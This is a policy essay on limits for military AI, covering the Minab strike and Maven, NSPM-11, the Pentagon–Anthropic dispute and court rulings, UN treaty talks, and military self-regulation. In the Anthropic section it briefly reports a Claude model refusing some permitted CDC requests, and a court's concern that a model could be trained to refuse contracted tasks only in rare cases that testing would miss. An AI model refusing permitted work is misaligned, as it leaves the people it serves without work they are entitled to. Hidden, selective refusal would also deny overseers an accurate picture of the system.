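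Software did play a part, according to these officials. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven helped cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the attack, relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because the software may have worked as designed while staff counted on a check it didn't perform.

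The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that Maven was part of a larger process in which humans kept the final authority. The evidence doesn't show that a machine chose to attack a school. We also can't tell from the public evidence whether slower planning without AI would have caught the mistake, because the database entry was wrong before Maven received it.

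No one from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site either. Hegseth had cut those teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had fallen from ten people to one. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and the officials couldn't tell whether one would have prevented the strike.

A UN fact-finding mission, which reported in September, is the only official inquiry to have published its conclusions. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. It also found that they had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, which Bloomberg's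 account of the Pentagon inquiry does not mention.

The finding of recklessness would be contested in court. Many lawyers consider recklessness enough for some war crimes under Additional Protocol I, but neither the United States nor Iran is a party to it, so a prosecutor would have to rely on customary law. The Rome Statute generally requires intent or knowledge.

CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the UN mission can't bring criminal cases. Its report isn't legally binding, though international courts could eventually use the findings. The White House and State Department rejected them, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, which could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council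 referred the case, and the United States could veto a referral.

Congress has had little more success in obtaining the Pentagon's findings. Lawmakers demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the report within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could postpone that deadline by describing the investigation as ongoing.

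Even a finished report may not lead to punishment. The day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone attack killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. The Army investigated and recommended no discipline, according to WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. An official told the Associated Press that the inquiry aimed to establish facts, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach.

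The Pentagon has been more open before. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Less than seven months later, Centcom published a redacted report of the investigation and announced administrative action against 16 people, though none faced criminal charges.

### Which limits carry a penalty?

Penalties depend partly on who breaks a limit and partly on whether the limit is an order, a law or a statement of principle.

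| Limit | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|
| Ban on deliberately attacking civilians | Prison, if a national or international court has jurisdiction and convicts |
| A commander's duty to prevent and punish breaches | Prison or military discipline, depending on the breach and what the commander knew |
| Rules of engagement and other lawful orders | Military discipline or a court martial |
| Binding ministry policy, such as Directive 3000.09 | Discipline is possible if an official disobeys a specific duty; the directive lists no penalties |
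| Unit procedures | Discipline if a commander has made them an order |
| Doctrine | None by itself, though ignoring it may be evidence of negligence |
| Article 36 review | The state breaks international law, but no body imposes a penalty |
| AI principles and political declarations | None, beyond criticism |

An officer who disobeys an order to get a second source could face a court martial, while a ministry that never reviewed or retested the software would probably face only criticism. Victims may also be unable to sue, because American courts usually refuse to judge combat decisions and the government's immunity blocks most claims for deaths in war.

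A legislature can penalise a ministry through its budget. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over records including unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. Congress could do the same for the Minab report, or withhold money for a targeting system until the Pentagon showed that the current version had passed its tests.

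## How far have governments and treaty talks settled the matter?

In 2026, governments gave their armed forces many orders about AI but rarely specified which decisions it may not take. British and Australian policies left officials to decide the human role for each weapon. American forces received the most new direction. Their leaders told them to adopt AI faster and promised new rules on autonomous weapons, but three months after the deadline the public had still not seen them.

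### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, using the administration's name for the Defense Department. The strategy puts speed first. It tells officials to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release, and argues that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. It also lets a group of officials waive requirements that no statute imposes, which include most of the Pentagon's limits on AI, although Directive 3000.09 has its own waiver procedure.

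One part of the strategy, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", deals directly with limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes this heading. The same part contains the instruction to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.

The effect of that clause depends on how much the law forbids. A drone that chose its own human targets could be lawful, for example, if it could distinguish fighters from civilians. Under the clause, a supplier couldn't forbid that use, and any stricter limit would have to come from the department or Congress. The strategy doesn't list any decisions that only a human may make.

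One of its projects is a network of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for managing battles and supporting decisions. The Pentagon announced new tools of this kind in June. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said they would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", NDTV reported, but an officer couldn't tell from that assurance what to check.

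### What NSPM-11 orders

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. The White House memorandum has four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models without delay.
- Adaptation: they should use commercial or open-source AI from several suppliers, and customise it or build their own where commercial products are unsuitable.
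- Assurance: AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it. No company may be able to disable, degrade or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads answer for meeting these obligations.

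The obligations listed under the accountability pillar concern civil liberties, not the approval of strikes. The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, to accuse rivals of neglecting it. Its closest substitute is controllability, defined as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A unit could arguably meet that definition by studying a drone's mistakes after an attack and correcting the software before the next one.

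NSPM-11 leaves the rules on weapons to the update of Directive 3000.09. The new version must promote "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, but the memorandum doesn't specify whether the Pentagon should tighten or loosen the requirement for human judgment.

The Pentagon must then review the directive every year. Frequent reviews make sense when the technology changes quickly, but they leave little time to update the doctrine and procedures that follow from the directive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow 300 days to revise a joint publication. Staff who started on the day a new directive appeared would finish about two months before its next review, and units would still have to rewrite their procedures and retrain their officers. A review that left the directive unchanged would avoid this problem.

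The clauses on contractors are more specific. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. An agency head may make an exception for up to a year and must report it to two presidential advisers within 30 days. These exceptions are more tightly controlled than waivers of the senior review for autonomous weapons, which have no expiry date under the 2023 version of the directive.

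Supporters and critics disagree about what the memorandum changes. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, presents the memorandum as a way to give troops the best AI while preserving clear accountability. Giovanni Rocco, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed its "meaningful steps" in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

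Two former officials assess the memorandum in more detail in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, finds "more continuity than change" and approves of keeping commanders accountable, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy.

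The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, is more hostile. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed first.

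Testing and accountability survive in general terms, as Horowitz says, but NSPM-11 rescinded nine specific prohibitions, including the one on removing humans from nuclear decisions, and its public text replaced them with nothing equally specific. Neither side can yet show that it is right about autonomous weapons. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the new directive could radically change the American approach (Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026)), but that depends on a text the public hasn't seen.

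### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Many observers see NSPM-11's clauses on contractors as a response to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. According to the California district court, Anthropic's terms for defence users permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

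In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails that Claude couldn't carry out such warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. He also argued that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

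When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

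Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

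Michael's memo contained several objections, and the California court examined the evidence for them.

| The department's objection | What the California court found |
|---|---|
| Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law | The defence terms had always included both limits, and the department had not previously treated them as a security risk |
| It wanted an approval role in operational decisions | Michael was referring to a suggestion that the department could call the company for an exception to a limit |
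| It could disable or alter Claude during an operation | It can't access, change or shut down a model that the department has deployed |
| An executive questioned Claude's use in an operation | The department identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection |
| It became hostile in the press | Both sides had aired their views in public, and the government unlawfully punished the company for its criticism |

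On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a fair process and misused the supply-chain law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system. The court also accepted that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes.

Anthropic brought a separate case in Washington because the department had also designated it under a second supply-chain law. In April, three appeal judges refused to suspend that designation while they considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). They ruled two to one for the department on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California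 conclusions but considered the company's motives irrelevant. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that its contract allowed.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, American coverage reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

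The two courts emphasised different facts about Claude, and both can be right. Anthropic can't access a model once the department is running it, but before delivery it can train the model to refuse certain tasks. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. These tests would easily expose a model that refused every targeting task, but might miss one that refused only in rare situations. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

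On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). For now the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the Washington ruling doesn't bar other agencies from buying it. Neither court was asked to decide how much autonomy a weapon should have.

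### Should a supplier set limits that the state has not?

Trump and Hegseth object that voters elect a president, not technology executives, to command the forces. Amodei accepted part of this in February, writing that Hegseth's department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He claimed only that his company could decline to supply its product for two uses.

Suppliers of ordinary equipment also set limits. An aircraft manufacturer states how much weight a wing can bear, and an air force that exceeds that limit is itself to blame if the wing breaks. Anthropic's case against using Claude in autonomous weapons is similar, because it depends on what the model can do reliably and would weaken as models improved. Its case against mass surveillance depends mainly on a view about what the law should forbid. The democratic objection is stronger there, since a legislature should settle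 that question, but a company doesn't have to sell a product for a purpose it considers wrong.

How a supplier enforces its limit also matters. If it refuses to sell, or sells on agreed terms, the army knows the limits in advance and can plan around them. A supplier that could switch the product off during a battle would hold power over troops who had no alternative, and NSPM-11 reasonably forbids that. Requiring officers to telephone a company for an exception would have a similar effect in a fast engagement, because a commander with ninety seconds to approve a strike could not wait for the company to decide.

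Even a well-founded limit in a contract gives the public weak protection, because it covers only one company's model and the buyer can avoid it by changing supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and in May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies. The analyst who uses the software may never see the contract. If a headquarters combined three models with different terms, its staff would need to know which rule applied to each step.

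Nguyen observes that the dispute did not settle who has the authority to set such limits, and argues that Congress does. This is the most persuasive answer if the limits are to be a lasting public rule. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal may delay a doubtful use or draw attention to it. Horowitz argues that the Pentagon should ask what the country gains by depriving itself of a leading AI company's technology.

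### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons, including any change to Directive 3000.09. These reports help legislators notice a change but don't stop the department from making it.

The defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 could go further, since the Senate committee's draft contains the ban on AI nuclear launch decisions and the clause on "ultimate human responsibility". Slotkin's separate bill on lethal strikes comes closer to the limit Anthropic wanted. But the House and Senate still had to agree on a joint text in mid-November, and negotiators often drop provisions that appear in only one chamber's version.

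Nguyen wants Congress to write the revised directive into law once the Pentagon has issued it. That would make the rules harder to reverse, but the directive has many pages of definitions and procedures, and NSPM-11 requires it to be reviewed every year. If Congress enacted all of it, officials would need new legislation to correct a definition that no longer fitted the equipment. Congress could instead enact a few short prohibitions, such as the nuclear ban, and leave the testing procedures to the Pentagon. Congress passes a defence authorisation act nearly every year, so it could amend those prohibitions without waiting long.

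A law also works only if officials obey it. Horowitz notes growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by Congress's rules. A statute would at least give courts and committees a definite text to apply, although few people could sue over a classified weapon.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The US military has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a type of task, and last added one in 2019 (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). A four-star officer would lead the new command, and each service would form a component of it, according to Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

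A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to set up the new combatant command. According to Vincent, the team's memo of 30 November gave the Pentagon until 31 December to consult Congress about the command's powers and until 7 January 2027 to send the president its choice of commander. A new combatant command requires legislation. The memo says that if Congress doesn't pass it, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", which suggests that the Pentagon would start with the powers it already has.

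The approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to integrate the forces with industry, build affordable uncrewed systems quickly and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap weapons. The mission statement doesn't mention human control, though it needn't repeat every rule. The public timetable gives dates for a commander, career fields and legislation, but none for doctrine on human decisions. The command could therefore begin buying and organising weapons before its officers know which decisions they must make themselves.

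The new command might also help write those rules. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of an army or navy. Special Operations Command, which has such powers, develops its own doctrine, and Congress could give the new command the same duty.

On the same day, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. Elon Musk, former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, founder of the drone maker Anduril, lead the study, and their report is due on 28 January 2027. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes him as saying that the future of warfare "is not about developing new strategies or new policies". The study is mainly meant to identify missing capabilities, so it is unlikely to supply the missing rules. Anduril would also profit from some of the purchases the study might recommend.

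### Two more years of UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as incendiary and blinding laser weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

The treaty talks' draft on autonomous weapons has two tiers. The first would prohibit weapons that nobody could use in line with the law of armed conflict. The second would restrict the rest, for example by requiring limits on their targets, area and duration. Existing law already forbids the use of first-tier weapons, so the prohibition would mainly help by describing them more precisely. The second tier would add more to existing law for the officer who sets a weapon's limits. The 2025 drafts did not adopt the ICRC's proposed ban on all autonomous weapons that target people.

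In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement in which 42 states, about a third of the parties, declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the experts agreed on the elements of an instrument but not on whether it would be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

The parties then met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference, which they hold about every five years. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and then recommend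 whether to make it binding.

*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. Both assessments are fair, because the experts now have a mandate to produce an instrument, but the states that opposed a treaty can still veto one in 2028.

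An army that waited for treaty rules would wait more than two years. A new CCW protocol takes effect six months after 20 states accept it, and it binds only the states that have accepted it. Rules agreed in late 2028 could hardly apply before mid-2029, and states would still have to turn them into policy, doctrine and procedures.

The 163 states could also negotiate outside the CCW. Canada and other governments did so in the 1990s, after the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines, and completed the mine ban convention in 1997. They finished quickly because opponents had no veto, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably bind many careful armies but leave out several of the main developers.

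### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Governments have found it easier to agree on texts that are not legally binding. One is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in February 2023 and nearly 60 states have endorsed. It covers decision-support software as well as weapons. Endorsing states commit to legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses and training that reduces automation bias. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the version that states endorsed in November 2023 omitted this provision.

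The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost the support of the United States and China. Both were among the roughly 60 countries that backed a call to action at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

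These texts can still help an army that wants to use them. An officer drafting a training course could turn the declaration's point about automation bias into an exercise without waiting for a treaty.

### Would an American rule last?

American policy on anti-personnel mines shows how often a limit can change when it depends on the president.

| Year | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Bill Clinton | Planned to stop using the mines outside Korea by 2003, and to join the ban by 2006 if alternatives were ready |
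| 2004 | George W. Bush | Dropped the plan to join and kept mines that deactivate themselves, for use anywhere |
| 2014 | Barack Obama | Limited use to the Korean Peninsula |
| 2020 | Donald Trump | Let commanders use self-deactivating mines anywhere |
| 2022 | Joe Biden | Restored the Korean limit |
| 2025 | Donald Trump | Hegseth reportedly rescinded Biden's policy |

An American officer commissioned in 2013 had served under five landmine policies by the end of 2025. Biden also made an exception to his own policy in November 2024, when he approved sending landmines to Ukraine.

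The 2024 framework on AI in national security followed the same pattern. The United States also voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025, after voting for resolutions on the subject in 2023 and 2024.

Directive 3000.09 has been much more stable. It remained in force from 2012 to 2023 under three presidents, and the 2023 revision kept its main requirements. One likely reason is that it forbids very little. A president who wants more autonomous weapons can approve them under the directive, whereas one who wanted to use mines outside Korea had to rescind the limit on mines. These two examples suggest, but can't prove, that a strict limit in executive policy is especially likely to be reversed when a president finds it inconvenient.

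Limits set in law have lasted longer than those set in policy. Congress banned exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992 and kept extending the ban for about two decades, while presidents changed the policy on using them. States can leave treaties, and five European states gave notice that they would leave the one banning these mines. But they had to give six months' notice, and a state that is at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends. The Pentagon can change a directive in a day, and a unit that relies on that directive to reserve decisions for humans may learn of the change after its officers have trained under the old version.

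## Should the military profession write its own limits first?

Officers write most doctrine and nearly all procedures, so they could put limits on their army's use of AI there now, without waiting for a minister, a legislature or the UN talks. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* urges Australian officers to do this, because the profession "must lead, not wait, for policymakers". Matthew Jones made the proposal in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Australian Army Journal* (2026), which carries a notice that contributors' views aren't necessarily the Army's.

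### Why officers might go first

Jones starts from a bargain between soldiers and society. In lectures at Cambridge in 1962, Sir John Hackett described soldiers as accepting "unlimited liability", meaning that duty may require them to give their lives. In return, Jones argues, society gives the profession autonomy, esteem and trust for as long as it keeps high standards of conduct and competence. If Australians came to believe that their Army let machines decide whom to kill, they might withdraw that trust, and the Army would lose some of its autonomy. Limits on AI would therefore protect the Army as well as the people it might attack.

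Samuel Huntington set out a political theory of this bargain in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He identified a profession by its expertise, its responsibility to society and its "corporateness", the sense among members that they form a distinct body. He recommended that civilians decide whether and why to fight, and leave officers to manage the fighting by their own standards. He expected an army treated this way to stay out of politics. On his view, writing rules for targeting software is part of an officer's job.

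In *The Challenges to the Australian Army Profession*, Stuart (2024) adapted these ideas into three pillars of jurisdiction, expertise and self-regulation. He called self-regulation perhaps the Army's most pressing concern. He also questioned Huntington's assumption that only officers are professionals. This matters for AI because the person who checks an image before a strike may be a corporal rather than an officer.

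Jones's next reason is that soldiers know the work. Australian gunners already let computers calculate firing data, which is faster than doing it by hand, but they require someone to check the result independently against maps and safety limits before the guns fire. A legislator would be unlikely to think of that rule, which keeps much of the speed and gives the checker a source of information other than the computer.

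He also wants the Army to write its rulebook before a crisis forces officers to improvise. A rule written after a scandal may deal only with the last mistake, and its authors may be defending what their own side did. But crises also produce evidence and political will. States adopted the four Geneva Conventions in 1949, after the Second World War had exposed failures in the older law. The argument for writing early is strongest for procedures, because units need them as soon as a war starts and can correct them later.

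Jones recommends wargames and other tests before the Army adopts new principles, to find out which existing rules already cover AI and where the gaps are.

### Is an army enough like a profession?

In *Does the Profession of Arms Exist?*, Phillip Hoglin doubts that the military is a profession. He points out that the government sets the Army's mission, budget, size and rules of engagement, and decides whether to use it at all. He finds no other profession with so little independence from government. He also notes that about a third of soldiers leave the permanent force shortly after their fourth year, and lose their membership of the profession when they do. The Australian Defence Force (ADF) didn't define the "profession of arms" in its doctrine until late 2021.

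These facts weaken the claim that the Army has a right to autonomy, but they don't show that officers should leave the rules to others. Airlines write procedures for their pilots without claiming that an airline is a profession. Officers can likewise write a good rule for a targeting cell whether or not sociologists classify them as professionals.

The comparison with medicine also supports self-regulation less than it first appears, because Australian doctors don't regulate themselves alone. Health ministers appoint the national Medical Board, which includes members of the public, and the ministers must approve its registration standards. A doctor whom a tribunal bars from practice can't keep practising at another hospital. No comparable outside body licenses army officers to approve strikes.

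The military profession also tests its members less often than law and medicine do. Stuart observed that most Australian Army courses depend on attendance and participation, and that some soldiers serve for years without further professional assessment. He contrasted this with lawyers and doctors, who must show every year that they remain fit to practise. An army with this system would have to start grading its officers if it wanted to certify them for AI-assisted targeting.

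### Civilian control

Morris Janowitz, an American sociologist, thought Huntington had separated politics from military technique too neatly. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960) he argued that nuclear weapons and limited wars gave even routine military decisions political consequences. He thought civilians were responsible for setting the standards that armed forces must meet, although they couldn't do so without military judgement.

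In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver describes the relationship between civilian leaders and the military as one between an employer and an employee who knows more about the work. Officers may follow their own preferences instead of the government's, which Feaver calls "shirking", so civilians have to monitor them and be able to punish them. He adds that elected civilians have a "right to be wrong", even when the officers' judgement is better.

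Suppose an army's doctrine forbids drones to attack people unless an officer approves each attack. The government has bought drones to stop a landing, and expects them to keep fighting after the enemy jams the links to their operators. In a crisis, ministers discover that the officers who wrote the doctrine have ruled this out. Feaver would have reason to call this shirking, however good the officers' motives were.

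The Army can largely meet this objection by telling ministers about the limit and accepting any change they make to it. Jones accepts that self-regulation operates within civilian control. An officer who disagrees with a change can advise against it, but must then obey unless the order is unlawful.

Stuart's pillars suggest where the Army should expect to be overruled. He holds that an army can't choose its own jurisdiction, meaning the service it provides and the limits of its role, because government, society and the military should settle that together. Whether a machine may kill someone whom no person has chosen to attack looks like a question of jurisdiction, since it concerns what violence society authorises. How old an image may be when an officer relies on it is a question of expertise. Stuart doesn't say so himself, but his scheme implies that officers can settle the question about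 images and only propose an answer to the one about killing.

Waiting for civilians to write the limits doesn't guarantee stricter ones. In NSPM-11, an elected president rescinded nine specific prohibitions on AI, and a British minister argued for taking the human out of the loop when required.

### A standard that officers built

Collateral damage estimation is the best evidence for the profession's expertise. The law forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, but it gives no method for predicting that harm. The American military developed one, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff set it out in an instruction in 2009.

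Staff first confirm the target and look for civilian buildings in the area the weapon could damage. If they find any, they try a smaller bomb, a different fuze or another direction of attack until those buildings are outside the area. If that fails, they estimate how many civilians would die, based on the type of building and the time of day. That estimate determines how senior the person approving the strike must be.

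Weapons testers and engineers supplied the measurements behind this method, which no legislature could have worked out in a debate. The method is also far more specific than any published AI principle, because an officer can check whether a building lies inside a circle.

Civilians still set an important part of the rule. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The *New York Times* reported that July that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he had approved them all. The threshold gave the decision to an accountable politician but apparently stopped none of the strikes that reached him. It may have discouraged commanders from proposing others.

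The method also has gaps that its users were badly placed to notice. It doesn't count passers-by, and it assumes that staff have identified the target correctly. In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal found that one in five of the coalition airstrikes they examined in northern Iraq had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Many of these deaths resulted from bad intelligence, and a better blast calculation would not have prevented them. Officers had written a good technical standard, but outsiders had to visit the sites to show how often strikes went wrong.

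### A limit that lasted until the first day of war

In the 1930s the United States accepted treaty rules that forbade submarines from sinking a merchant ship before moving its crew and passengers to a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. American submarines then sank more than 1,000 Japanese merchant ships.

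Naval officers had prepared for the order for months, with little involvement from civilian leaders, according to the historian Joel Holwitt's *"Execute against Japan"* (2009). To obey the rule, a submarine would have had to surface near ships that might be armed and give up its best means of cutting off Japan's supplies. Nobody punished the Americans who abandoned it. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the Americans had fought in the same way.

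This precedent is evidence that written limits in general may not last, since the navy hadn't written the rule for itself and the treaty didn't preserve it. It is more direct evidence against assuming that officers will always choose the stricter rule, because a naval officer issued the looser one. The unpublished American targeting doctrine of April 2026, which forecasts completely autonomous systems, shows that officers still write permissive texts as well as cautious ones.

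Even Stuart expects limits on AI to come under this kind of pressure. In a speech of 20 May 2026, published by the Australian Army (2026), he said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed how the momentum of war would "override the concerns of international ethics, law, and the illusion of control". He considered autonomous warfare inevitable and expected it soon. He warned that Australian soldiers would face machines that decide to kill, even if Australia chose not to use them. He expected the Army to tread an exceptionally fine line between ethics and military expediency, though he didn't propose abandoning ethics.

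James Carlini argues more bluntly against unilateral limits in International Policy Digest. He cites Vietnam, where American forces often fought under tighter rules of engagement than their opponents, as a mistake not to repeat with AI. But many of those restrictions came from Washington, so the example is better evidence against limits imposed on officers than against limits they write themselves.

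Some limits do survive a major war. The United States didn't ratify the 1925 ban on using poison gas until 1975, yet it didn't use gas in combat during the Second World War. President Franklin Roosevelt promised in 1943 not to use it first. Both sides feared retaliation and gas offered no decisive advantage, but neither condition held for the submarine rule.

A rule that an officer must approve every attack on a person falls between these cases. It hinders operations little while communications work, but may hinder them severely when an enemy jams communications. Officers who want the rule to last should therefore decide in peacetime what happens during jamming and name the person who may suspend the rule. Any suspension should be narrow, unlike Stark's order, which removed the submarine rule across an ocean for the rest of the war.

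### When a force polices itself

Murder was already a crime when Australian special forces unlawfully killed prisoners and civilians in Afghanistan, and the inquiry led by Paul Brereton concluded that none of the killings had happened in the heat of battle. Discipline failed inside small units whose members protected each other. False reports hid the killings from commanders, who tended to dismiss complaints from Afghans as Taliban propaganda or attempts to get compensation.

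Stuart has also blamed Australia's command arrangements, citing a 2022 study by Major General Andrew Hocking that found them "excessively complex". Australia's two largest forces shared a base but had no common Australian tactical commander, and they applied the same ADF rules differently. A standard for AI could fail in the same way if two targeting cells had identical procedures but one treated a second source as essential and the other treated it as a formality.

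The Army did help to uncover the killings. Samantha Crompvoets, a sociologist, heard accounts of them while studying the special forces for the Army's leaders, and the Chief of Army asked the Inspector-General of the ADF to investigate. But the inspector-general is a statutory official outside the chain of command, and Brereton was a civilian judge as well as a reserve general. Self-regulation worked only when the Army brought in people the units didn't control, and it was slow. The killings happened between 2009 and 2013, the inquiry reported in 2020, and police first arrested a former soldier in March 2023.

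According to The Strategist's *Australian Army chief leaves legacy and an open door for further professionalisation*, the Army's capacity for self-regulation shrank during and after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In his May speech, Stuart, the Army chief, acknowledged a "trust deficit" and cited as evidence that at least ten external bodies now regulate the Army's professional judgement. His main remedy was the *Sword and Baton*, a written code for generals. Generals must accept it before receiving the insignia of their rank, and must hold themselves to account before the institution has to.

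The code puts responsibility on the people who set the pace of operations, which would help keep junior staff from taking all the blame for an AI-assisted mistake. But it relies heavily on generals judging themselves. Stuart said he would be "ultimately accountable" if the institution failed systemically, but he didn't say who outside the Army would decide that it had failed.

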